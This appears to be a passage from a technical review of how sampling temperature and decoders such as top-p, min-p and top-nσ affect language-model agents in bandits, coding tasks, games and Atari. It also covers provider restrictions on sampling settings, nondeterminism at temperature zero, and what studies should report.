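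In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 predict a reward for each of 16 arms from the arm's features and the results so far, and a program chose the arm with the highest prediction. In their test with a linear reward function, lowering the temperature over time gave lower regret than any fixed temperature they tried. A fixed high temperature kept adding noise to the predictions after the model had learned enough, and a fixed low one led to too little exploration at the start. In true Thompson sampling, the spread of the sampled predictions narrows as evidence accumulates. Nothing forces the spread of a language model's sampled predictions to match its real uncertainty, so the temperature schedule narrows it instead.

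Sun and colleagues also tested a version that put the randomness in the choice of arm instead of the model's predictions. The model predicted rewards at T = 0, and a formula gave each of the other arms a lower probability the further its predicted reward was below the best. This version had higher regret than the one with sampled predictions, but its results varied less between trials. Both versions had lower regret than one in which the model was asked to pick an arm directly.

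Sampling a guess also helps when one decision takes several moves. Arumugam and Griffiths gave models eight attempts to open a lock with a code of three distinct digits, and provided clues after each digit. Their method sampled a whole code that fitted the clues and then entered it. Adding noise to each digit separately would often produce codes the clues had already ruled out. With all its temperatures at 1, the method had lower regret than three earlier designs for language-model agents.

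The final call must still act correctly on the sampled hypothesis. In a game about swimming up a river against a random current, GPT-4o sometimes misread the probabilities in its hypothesis or failed to plan ahead, and its regret grew almost linearly. The reasoning model o1-mini matched the classic algorithm on a river with three positions but failed with four.

Even perfect Thompson sampling can miss useful information. In another of Arumugam and Griffiths' tests, one of ten arms always pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. An eleventh arm pays at most 0.5, but the exact amount reveals which arm pays 1. The best plan is to try the eleventh arm once and then choose the winning arm every time. A player using Thompson sampling never tries the eleventh arm, because it picks the best arm under a sampled guess, and under every possible guess one of the ten ordinary arms pays more. A version that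 weighed expected losses against the information gained found the best plan. Sampling the guess at a higher temperature would not help if the player still chose the best arm for that guess.

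## Long episodes with many actions

A software agent may issue hundreds of commands before it finishes a task, and an agent playing a video game may choose an action many times a second. These agents can fail in three ways: they can produce an invalid action, fall into a loop of repeating an action that has already achieved nothing, or take a legal but poor action, such as an edit that breaks working code. Raising the temperature tends to make invalid actions more common and loops rarer. Its effect on poor legal actions depends on how well the model ranks its options. Small risks at each step also add up over an episode, as the 40-turn calculation in the theory section shows.

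### Malformed commands at high temperature

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with seven samplers at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. In one experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B tried to fix 100 reported issues in real software projects, with at most 250 steps for each. An issue counted as resolved only if the agent's code passed the project's tests. The task has no opponent, so the results are evidence about long sequences of actions, not about strategic play. The table gives the share of issues resolved with five of the samplers.

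| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | All | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | The 50 most probable | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The smallest set holding 90% of the probability | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Those at least a tenth as probable as the top token | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Those with scores within one standard deviation of the highest | 36% | 45% | 51% |

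At T = 1, all seven samplers resolved between 33 and 37 percent of issues, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. At T = 2, top-nσ resolved 51 issues and top-p resolved none.

Top-nσ sets its cutoff using the model's scores instead of its probabilities. It keeps token i if

zᵢ ≥ z_max − nσ

where z_max is the highest score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the whole vocabulary. Suppose the highest score is 20 and σ is 3. With n = 1, the sampler keeps every token that scores at least 17. A temperature of 2 halves all the scores, so the highest becomes 10, σ becomes 1.5 and the cutoff becomes 8.5, which is half of 17. The same tokens pass. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, prove that this holds at every temperature. Temperature then only moves probability around among the tokens that the cutoff has already let through.

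As the theory section showed, top-p doesn't exclude unlikely tokens when the software applies it after temperature. Suppose the one token that correctly continues a command has a probability of 99.9 percent at T = 1, and 50,000 wrong tokens share the rest equally. At T = 2, the right token's probability falls to about 12 percent. With p = 0.9, top-p then keeps about 44,000 of the wrong tokens, and the agent types the right token only about 14 percent of the time. Top-nσ with n = 1 keeps only the right token at any temperature.

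When Roush and colleagues had ten models write long stories, the median number of tokens that top-p kept at each step rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. The median for top-nσ stayed at 1. Top-k also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but with k = 50 it keeps 50 even where only one can continue a command correctly, so it can still sample a wrong one.

The coding agents failed because their commands were malformed. One stray character or broken quotation mark can make a command unreadable. Across three Qwen3.5 models at T = 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 malformed commands per episode, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At T = 2 the program stopped the top-p agents after three to nine steps, before they could submit any code, so there was little planning to judge.

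The top-nσ results are weaker evidence that good plans survive a high temperature. In the story test at T = 1, top-nσ left only one token to choose from on 52 percent of steps, so an agent using it at T = 2 behaves far less randomly than the setting suggests. The rise from 36 to 51 percent in the table may also be due to chance, because on 100 fresh issues the same agent resolved 46 percent at both temperatures. Top-p, by contrast, failed again on the fresh issues and on larger Qwen3.5 models.

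It did not appear in Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family. At T = 1.5, this model resolved 49 to 55 percent of 100 issues under every sampler tested. In a separate writing test at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token for Gemma and tens of thousands for several other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit built into Gemma's scores keeps its distribution concentrated, but they did not test this. So the temperature at which top-p breaks down depends on the model. The experiment included no coding agents at temperatures below 1, so it doesn't show whether greedy decoding would have beaten ordinary sampling.

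### Gathering games and playing them

An agent that learns from its own games needs variety as well as valid moves. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-7B, a small and now old model, play 1,000 games against itself in each of six games from GTBench. They scored each action in a given position by the share of games in which the player who took it went on to win. They trained the model first to imitate the actions that scored above one half, then to prefer those actions to the rest. Its average win rate against four opponents rose from 32 to 50 percent.

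Greedy self-play would give this method almost nothing to learn from. In a game without chance, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, two greedy copies would play the same game 1,000 times. If one side won, all its moves would score 1, including its mistakes, and there would be no alternative moves to compare them with.

One study gathered games at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.2. The variety of actions peaked between 0.7 and 1, then fell at higher temperatures because more games contained actions that the program couldn't read. The share of valid games peaked between 0.5 and 0.7. Training on games gathered at 0.7 produced the highest win rate.

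That result gives the best temperature for gathering training games, at least for this model. The trained model played its test games at 0.2, but the study did not include a search for the best playing temperature. In GTBench's temperature sweep, the warmer of two otherwise identical players did worse in deterministic games, which suggests that playing calls for a lower temperature than gathering training games. The model can still learn from a poor move in a training game, but in a match such a move only lowers its score.

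Games were also less often valid at 0.2 than at 0.5, possibly because a model whose most likely output is invalid will keep producing it at a low temperature, as in the example of the chess program that kept requesting another move. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a hint of the same effect in *OPT-BENCH*, where models made repeated attempts at puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. When GPT-4o could see its earlier attempts, it failed to produce a valid solution for 28 percent of the puzzles at T = 0 and 18 percent at 0.2. Without that history, it failed for 24 percent at T = 0 and 28 percent at 0.2. There were 50 puzzles, so these differences of five puzzles and two could easily be chance.

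### Loops at low temperature

A loop can consist entirely of valid actions. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) say that an agent loops when it repeats an earlier command with the same arguments and gets the same result. In one of their examples, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times. It never marks the server it finds as visited, so every search returns the same one.

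If an agent sees only the current state, and its action leaves that state unchanged, greedy decoding will choose the same action forever. Most language-model agents also see a record of their earlier steps, so their input changes each time, but that record can reinforce repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that the more often a pattern appears in the text, the more likely a model is to repeat it, and that greedy decoding offers no way to try another path.

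A higher temperature can help an agent stop repeating an action. Suppose that each action is a single token and that the odds of repeating the last action are 9 to 1 at T = 1. If those odds stay fixed, the agent takes an average of 82 choices to try something else at T = 0.5, 10 at T = 1 and 4 at T = 2, while a greedy agent never does. Now suppose that each repetition doubles the odds at T = 1. The chance that the agent never tries anything else is then 81 percent at T = 1 and 35 percent at T = 2. Sampling makes an early escape more likely, but it can't guarantee one when the odds of repeating grow this way.

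An agent can get stuck in a loop while reasoning, before it takes any action. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, looped in 30 percent of its responses under greedy decoding, while that stronger model hardly looped. The paper attributes looping to small errors, related from one step to the next, that greedy or low-temperature decoding amplifies.

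Roush and colleagues tested greedy decoding on two sets of mathematics problems, and between 50 and 61 percent of the reasoning traces ended in a loop. On the first set, six small and medium-sized models solved an average of 31 percent of the problems with greedy decoding and 40 percent with top-nσ at T = 1. Mathematics problems have one right answer, but a model using greedy decoding may never reach it. The argument that greedy decoding suits games with one best move would apply to these problems too, but it leaves out this possibility because it treats a choice as a single draw.

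Many loops have causes that temperature doesn't address, such as missing information about earlier steps. Sampling can make the agent try something else, but it doesn't restore that information. Chen and colleagues found that a Qwen3-8B agent looped in 29 percent of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57 percent when it had to summarise older steps to save space. When they deleted the most recent command and its result from recorded histories, the chance that the agent would immediately repeat that command rose from 3 to 49 percent.

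A model may favour an action that has just failed, even when its input shows the failure. Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in several hidden tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They examined 208 failed states in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One of the models, LLaDA, assigned a higher probability to the failed action than to a useful alternative, and changing the goal hardly affected this. Repeated sampling produced sensible alternatives, but most of the probability stayed on the failed action.

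To remedy this, they sampled 20 candidate actions and favoured those that made the stated task most probable, given what had happened so far. At a temperature of 0.9, this raised LLaDA's success rate in ALFWorld from 9 to 16 percent.

Runs with loops fail more often, but preventing loops doesn't always raise the success rate much. Across six models, Chen and colleagues report that 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. When they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57 to 6 percent, but success rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. Success rose more for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

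A setting that ends loops can also bring back malformed commands. Roush and colleagues modified top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens, so the sampler can always break out of a repetition. In stories written at T = 2, the share that ended in a loop fell from 75 to 2 percent, and the quality stayed the same. Coding agents got worse, and their malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per episode at T = 2. The same rule applies to every token, so it keeps a second option when an agent is deciding what to do next, which is useful, but also when the agent is halfway through typing a file name, which is harmful.

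### Greedy and sampled play on Atari

Malformed output is not a problem in the Atari experiments in Li and Shi (2026), *The Latent Bridge*. The player is a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model that chooses about 15 actions per second of play. A small trained component, the action head, scores each joystick action, so temperature acts directly on a distribution over legal actions. In two versions, a slower reasoning model also sends advice about once a second, either as text or as a learned signal that the fast model reads in place of words. Each score in the table averages 12 episodes of at most 500 actions.

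| Game | Advice | Greedy | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | None | 107 | 107 |
| Space Invaders | Text | 18 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | Learned signal | 15 | 117 |
| Enduro | None | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | Text | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Enduro | Learned signal | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| RoadRunner | None | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Text | 475 | 25 |
| RoadRunner | Learned signal | 608 | 17 |

In Space Invaders, greedy decoding hurt only the two players that received advice. Li and Shi attribute such collapses to the action head, which performs poorly on the unfamiliar input that the advice adds. Adding text advice changed the top-ranked action in 89 percent of a sample of game states, but the probability of the original top action fell only from 37 to 19 percent on average. A greedy player stops choosing an action once it loses first place, while a sampling player still chooses it about half as often as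 before. Sampling therefore reduced the damage from a bad change in the ranking. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a second run at T = 1 the three players averaged 135, 162 and 142.

RoadRunner, a chase game, gave the opposite result. Without advice, the player ranked doing nothing highest, even as the coyote closed in, and scored zero. With advice to head right, the greedy player scored well. A temperature of just 0.3 cut the score from 608 to 17 with the learned signal and from 475 to 142 with text. Li and Shi say that scoring in this game depends on one precise action, so departing from a correct top choice sharply lowers the score. In the racing game Enduro, sampling also lowered the scores of players that received advice, but all the scores were close to zero and the differences were only about five points.

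The covariance formula from the theory section fits both patterns if the advice moved a good action to the top of the ranking in RoadRunner and a bad one in Space Invaders. In a long episode, similar screens follow one another, so a greedy player that ranks the wrong action first may repeat the error for hundreds of steps.

### When every episode is the same

Deterministic play can also make a comparison between agents look far more certain than it is. In the game Q*bert, the greedy player with text advice scored exactly 125 in all 12 episodes, and the one with the learned signal scored exactly 50. Twelve identical episodes provide no more information than one, yet a standard significance test on these scores gives a p-value below 0.001. At T = 1, the order reversed in one run, where the learned signal averaged 250 and text 88. In another run, the two were almost level, at 188 and 177.

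In Seaquest, the greedy player scored 80 in every episode with the learned signal and averaged 63 with text. Sampling at T = 1 raised the scores to 135 with the signal and 143 with text, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The players do best at different settings, so sampling them all at the same temperature isn't a full solution. Li and Shi therefore chose a decoding rule for each player using episodes from two of three random seeds, tested it on the third, and repeated this until each seed had served as the test. The learned signal had appeared to beat text in four of seven games when every player used greedy decoding, but with separately chosen settings it clearly won two and tied the other five.

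Results that don't vary within one experiment can still differ in a second one. In RoadRunner, the greedy player with the learned signal averaged 608 in one run and 967 in an earlier one. Li and Shi attribute the gap to tiny rounding differences in the slower model's calculations, which changed its advice even though it also used greedy decoding.

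## Decoding settings in deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far depended on researchers being able to set the temperature. Users can no longer set it for many commercially hosted models.

### What users can still set

Programs reach hosted models through an API, which accepts a prompt along with settings. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. These models always reason, and an effort setting controls how much. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic returns an error if any of the three settings has a non-default value, as it did for Opus 4.7. Users can turn off Opus 5's reasoning at the "high" effort level or below, but even then they can't change the temperature.

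AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the sampling settings that an earlier model accepts. Temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, a request can't specify both, and top-k isn't available. The top-p value suggests that the default sampler may cut off the least likely tokens, which together hold the last 1 percent of the probability.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model accepts temperature, top-p and requests for token log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that effort level, so their users can't set a temperature.

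Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Open-weight reasoning models also loop at low temperatures, as the previous section showed. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google now ignores all three settings, and it plans to return an error when they are set in future generations. Google's notice of these changes covers all later Gemini releases, so it should apply to the model that Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in October in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

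| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Users must omit them | Always on |
| Claude Opus 5 | Non-default values return an error | Can be off at "high" effort or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | No "none" level |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning off | Can be off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Lowest level is "minimal" |
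| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ignored | Lowest level is "low" |

Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends controlling determinism through the thinking level and a response schema, which fixes the format of the answer. A schema should reduce invalid actions, but it doesn't determine which legal move the model plays. The thinking level may well affect how much the moves vary, since Foster's models chose more rigidly after reasoning. But it also changes how well the model analyses the position, so it can't replace a setting that changes only the sampling.

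### How the restrictions affect research

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The request still succeeds, which can do more damage than rejecting the setting. A researcher who ran a temperature sweep this way would get samples from the same distribution at every temperature and might report that temperature has no effect. A simple check is to ask for a random word 50 times at T = 0 and 50 times at T = 1. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

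Researchers also can't extend some earlier tests to newer models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun varied the temperature of Claude Haiku 4.5 in their bluffing game. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on the model's successor, Haiku 5.5. A larger version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's inconclusive test would have to use an older model or another company's.

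Researchers are moving temperature sweeps to open-weight models, as in Foster's matching-pennies study, because they can run these models on their own machines with any sampler. They can also use a hosted model with its reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Luna accepts a temperature setting in that mode, but the results may not apply to Luna when it reasons. The strongest hosted models can't be run on researchers' own machines or with reasoning turned off, so there is little direct evidence about how temperature affects their play.

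OpenAI's rule also makes it easy to change reasoning and sampling at the same time. If a researcher compares immediate answers at T = 0 with reasoned answers, for which OpenAI sets the temperature, any difference in play could come from either one. Adding immediate answers at the default temperature would help separate the two effects.

A researcher who loses access to log-probabilities also has to estimate the probability of each single-token move from repeated answers, instead of reading it off from one request.

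A program can still imitate a lower temperature from outside. It asks for two independent answers and plays the move if they agree. Otherwise, it discards both and asks for two more. If the model picks move i with probability pᵢ, the program plays it with probability

pᵢ² / Σⱼ pⱼ²

which is what a temperature of 0.5 does to single-token moves. In the four-move example from the first section, the program needs 2.3 pairs on average, or between four and five requests per move. Requiring three answers to agree corresponds to a temperature of one third. Like the majority vote in the theory section, this method acts on the whole action distribution, so it also works on a reasoning model. It can't imitate a temperature above 1, because agreement always favours the more probable moves.

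### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same token scores, but on a hosted service the scores can differ slightly from one run to the next.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model's scores come from long chains of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

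A service usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic. To keep the hardware busy, the software may divide the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. A model's move can then depend on how many other people are using the service.

Under greedy decoding, such small differences change the chosen token only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If rounding moves one token's score by one step relative to another's, the odds between them change by a factor of e^0.125, or about 1.13. An even split between two tokens becomes 53 to 47, and greedy decoding may switch from one to the other. A sampler at T = 1 that reused the same random draw would switch only if the draw fell within the three percentage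 points that moved between the tokens. If the leading token has 90 percent of the probability, a change this small never affects greedy decoding but can occasionally change a sampled choice.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's answers vary at T = 0. It asked a large open-weight Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The remaining differences arose at later points where the most likely tokens were nearly tied.

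Longer outputs contain more near-ties between tokens, where rounding can change which one is chosen, so reasoning models are especially exposed to this problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model with greedy decoding on different hardware and with different batch sizes. Its accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Li and Shi attributed the gap between two runs of their greedy RoadRunner player to rounding.

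The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 shorter answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. With such software and a fixed seed, which makes the random draws repeatable, sampling at T = 1 is also reproducible, so researchers don't need greedy decoding to get repeatable games.

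Only whoever runs the model can make this change. Sending a seed to a hosted model is a less reliable way to get repeatable output. Google Cloud makes a best effort to repeat the response but does not guarantee it.

### How one changed move alters a game

When two options are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks. In a single answer this may change only the wording, but in a game it can change every later position. For example, if two opening moves in chess are almost tied, rounding may make the model choose the queen's pawn instead of the king's pawn. The opponent then replies to a different move, and the model's next input contains a different record of the game. From that point, the two games can differ as much as any two games between the same players.

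If rounding has a 1 percent chance of changing a move on each turn, and the opponent is deterministic, two runs of a 40-turn game have a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) of staying identical. At 5 percent per turn, the chance falls to 13 percent. A model that writes a long reasoning trace before each move has many more chances to diverge. If one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change it, a trace of 10,000 tokens has a 63 percent chance of at least one change. Many of these changes would affect only the phrasing of the argument, but some could change the move.

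The variation between games played with greedy decoding on a hosted service is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling. Twenty such games may share the same opening for many moves and then split into two or three versions, so they provide less information than 20 independent games. How often each version appears depends on the service's traffic, which the researcher cannot control or report. Varying the starting positions, as the Leela tournaments did, gives a more useful spread of games.

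Rounding also leaves a strong preference for one move unchanged, so a predictable model can still be exploited. For example, a model that puts 90 percent of its probability on rock would still play rock almost every time under greedy decoding.

### Inconsistent advice in military simulations

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth measured how much a model's strategic advice varies when it writes recommendations in its own words instead of choosing from a list of moves. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones, a fictional military crisis between the United States and China.

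The researchers compared the replies with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, so two replies can count as similar even if they describe the same plan in different words. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches each list from the first reply with the most similar list from the second and averages the similarities. Inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of replies. If three replies had pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average would be 0.6 and the inconsistency 0.4.

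Inconsistency fell as the researchers lowered the temperature, but it was still substantial at 0.2. For most models, rewording the prompt at T = 0 without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than sampling did. Foster later found the same sensitivity in a much simpler game, where Gemma 4's choice could depend entirely on which option came first. Some of the variation at T = 0 may have come from the hosted services rather than the rewording. A researcher could measure that part by sending the same prompt repeatedly at T = 0, then subtract it from the total.

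A low inconsistency score doesn't mean the advice is good. A model that recommends an immediate attack every time scores a perfect 0, while one that alternates between two sound ways to avoid war scores worse. The simulations had no payoffs, so they couldn't measure decision quality. The score can also miss an important difference when only a few words change, as between "open fire if approached" and "hold fire if approached".

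People who rely on a model's strategic advice may still want it to be consistent. If the recommendation changes each time they ask, they can't treat any single reply as the model's settled recommendation. Lowering the temperature would hide some of the disagreement between replies without resolving it, so asking several times and reading all the replies is more informative.

### Comparing results across studies

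Published game studies have used very different settings. Kingston and colleagues ran their main poker tests at a temperature of 0. Kolasani and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 1 for most of their chess games, and Foster's main experiment set both to 1 for the open-weight models. Balogh and Jelasity included a sampler with a top-p of 0.9. The next table shows how much these settings could change the results of a single model whose moves are one token each. Its blunder rate comes from the four-move example, in which it plays D 5 percent of the time at T = 1. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose it plays rock 77 percent of the time, paper 12 percent and scissors 11 percent at T = 1. These are the average shares that Vidler and Walsh measured in single games.

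| Setting | Blunders per 10,000 moves | Share of rock |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0 | 100% |
| T = 0.3, top-p 1 | 2 | 99.6% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 77% |
| T = 1, top-p 1 | 500 | 77% |

Tests of this model at T = 0.3 would show careful chess and an extreme bias towards rock in rock-paper-scissors, while tests at T = 1 with a top-p of 1 would show reckless chess and a milder bias. A top-p of 0.9 removes the chess blunder but has no effect on rock-paper-scissors, because rock and paper together hold only 89 percent of the probability, so the sampler also keeps scissors.

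Blunder rates and measures of predictability are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the sampling settings match. The same is true of fitted values of λ, which reflect both a model's preferences and its temperature, and of findings made only at T = 0, such as the finding that OLMo ignores the game state in Kuhn poker.

Using the same temperature and top-p values may not be enough to make two models sample in the same way. Google Cloud's documentation describes a sampler that applies top-k, then top-p and finally temperature, the reverse of the usual order. As the first section showed, the same values can then leave a different set of moves to sample from.

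Sampling settings can also distort comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the chess benchmark, some reasoning models didn't use the standard temperature. The gap in blunder rates between GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini is probably too large for sampling to explain, but a gap of a few points could be due to the settings. Differences between models tested in one study at the same settings are more reliable, although even then the models' ranking can depend on the decoding rule, as it did in the Leela tournaments.

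Effort levels create a similar problem because the same label can mean different things on different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens allotted to each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Models can also have different defaults. Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" and Fable 5.2 to "high", so a study that compared them without setting the effort would run Fable 5.2 at a higher level.

### What a study should report

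A study should report both temperature and top-p, because the effect of each depends on the other. It should also report any top-k limit and the order in which the sampler applies these settings. If the provider fixes the settings, the study should report that, along with the exact model version and the date. A study that reports only "default settings" will be hard to interpret once the provider changes them.

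Readers also need to know whether the settings applied to the reasoning, the answer or both. As the first section showed, most of a reasoning model's variation remains when temperature affects only the answer token. Where temperature is fixed, the effort level is the main setting left to report.

Studies should also report the token limit, since reasoning can use it up. Anthropic counts Fable 5.2's reasoning tokens towards the limit, so a response can end before the model writes any visible text. If a program replaces empty answers with a default move, it records decisions the model never made, as happened with Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

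Seeds let other researchers repeat the random draws only if the scores are also the same. For an open-weight model, reproducing the scores requires reporting the hardware, number format and batch size, or using software whose results don't depend on the batch. For a hosted model, repeated runs are more useful than a seed. If a model plays a certain blunder 5 percent of the time, 20 repeats of the position will miss it in 36 percent of cases, and 60 repeats will miss it in 5 percent. Repeats should cover several wordings of the prompt and several orders of the options, with separate results for each, since averaging can hide that a model always makes the same choice under a given wording or order. For a hosted model, they should also include T = 0.

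A study should report the rate of invalid actions at every setting and how the program handled them. Suppose a player takes an invalid action in 5 percent of its games at a low temperature and 30 percent at a high one, and wins 60 percent of the remaining games at both. If the researchers discard the games with invalid actions, temperature appears to make no difference. If an invalid action forfeits the game, the win rate is 57 percent at the low temperature and 42 percent at the high one. If the program asks for another answer, the result also depends on how many attempts it allows, as Fauber's chess test showed.
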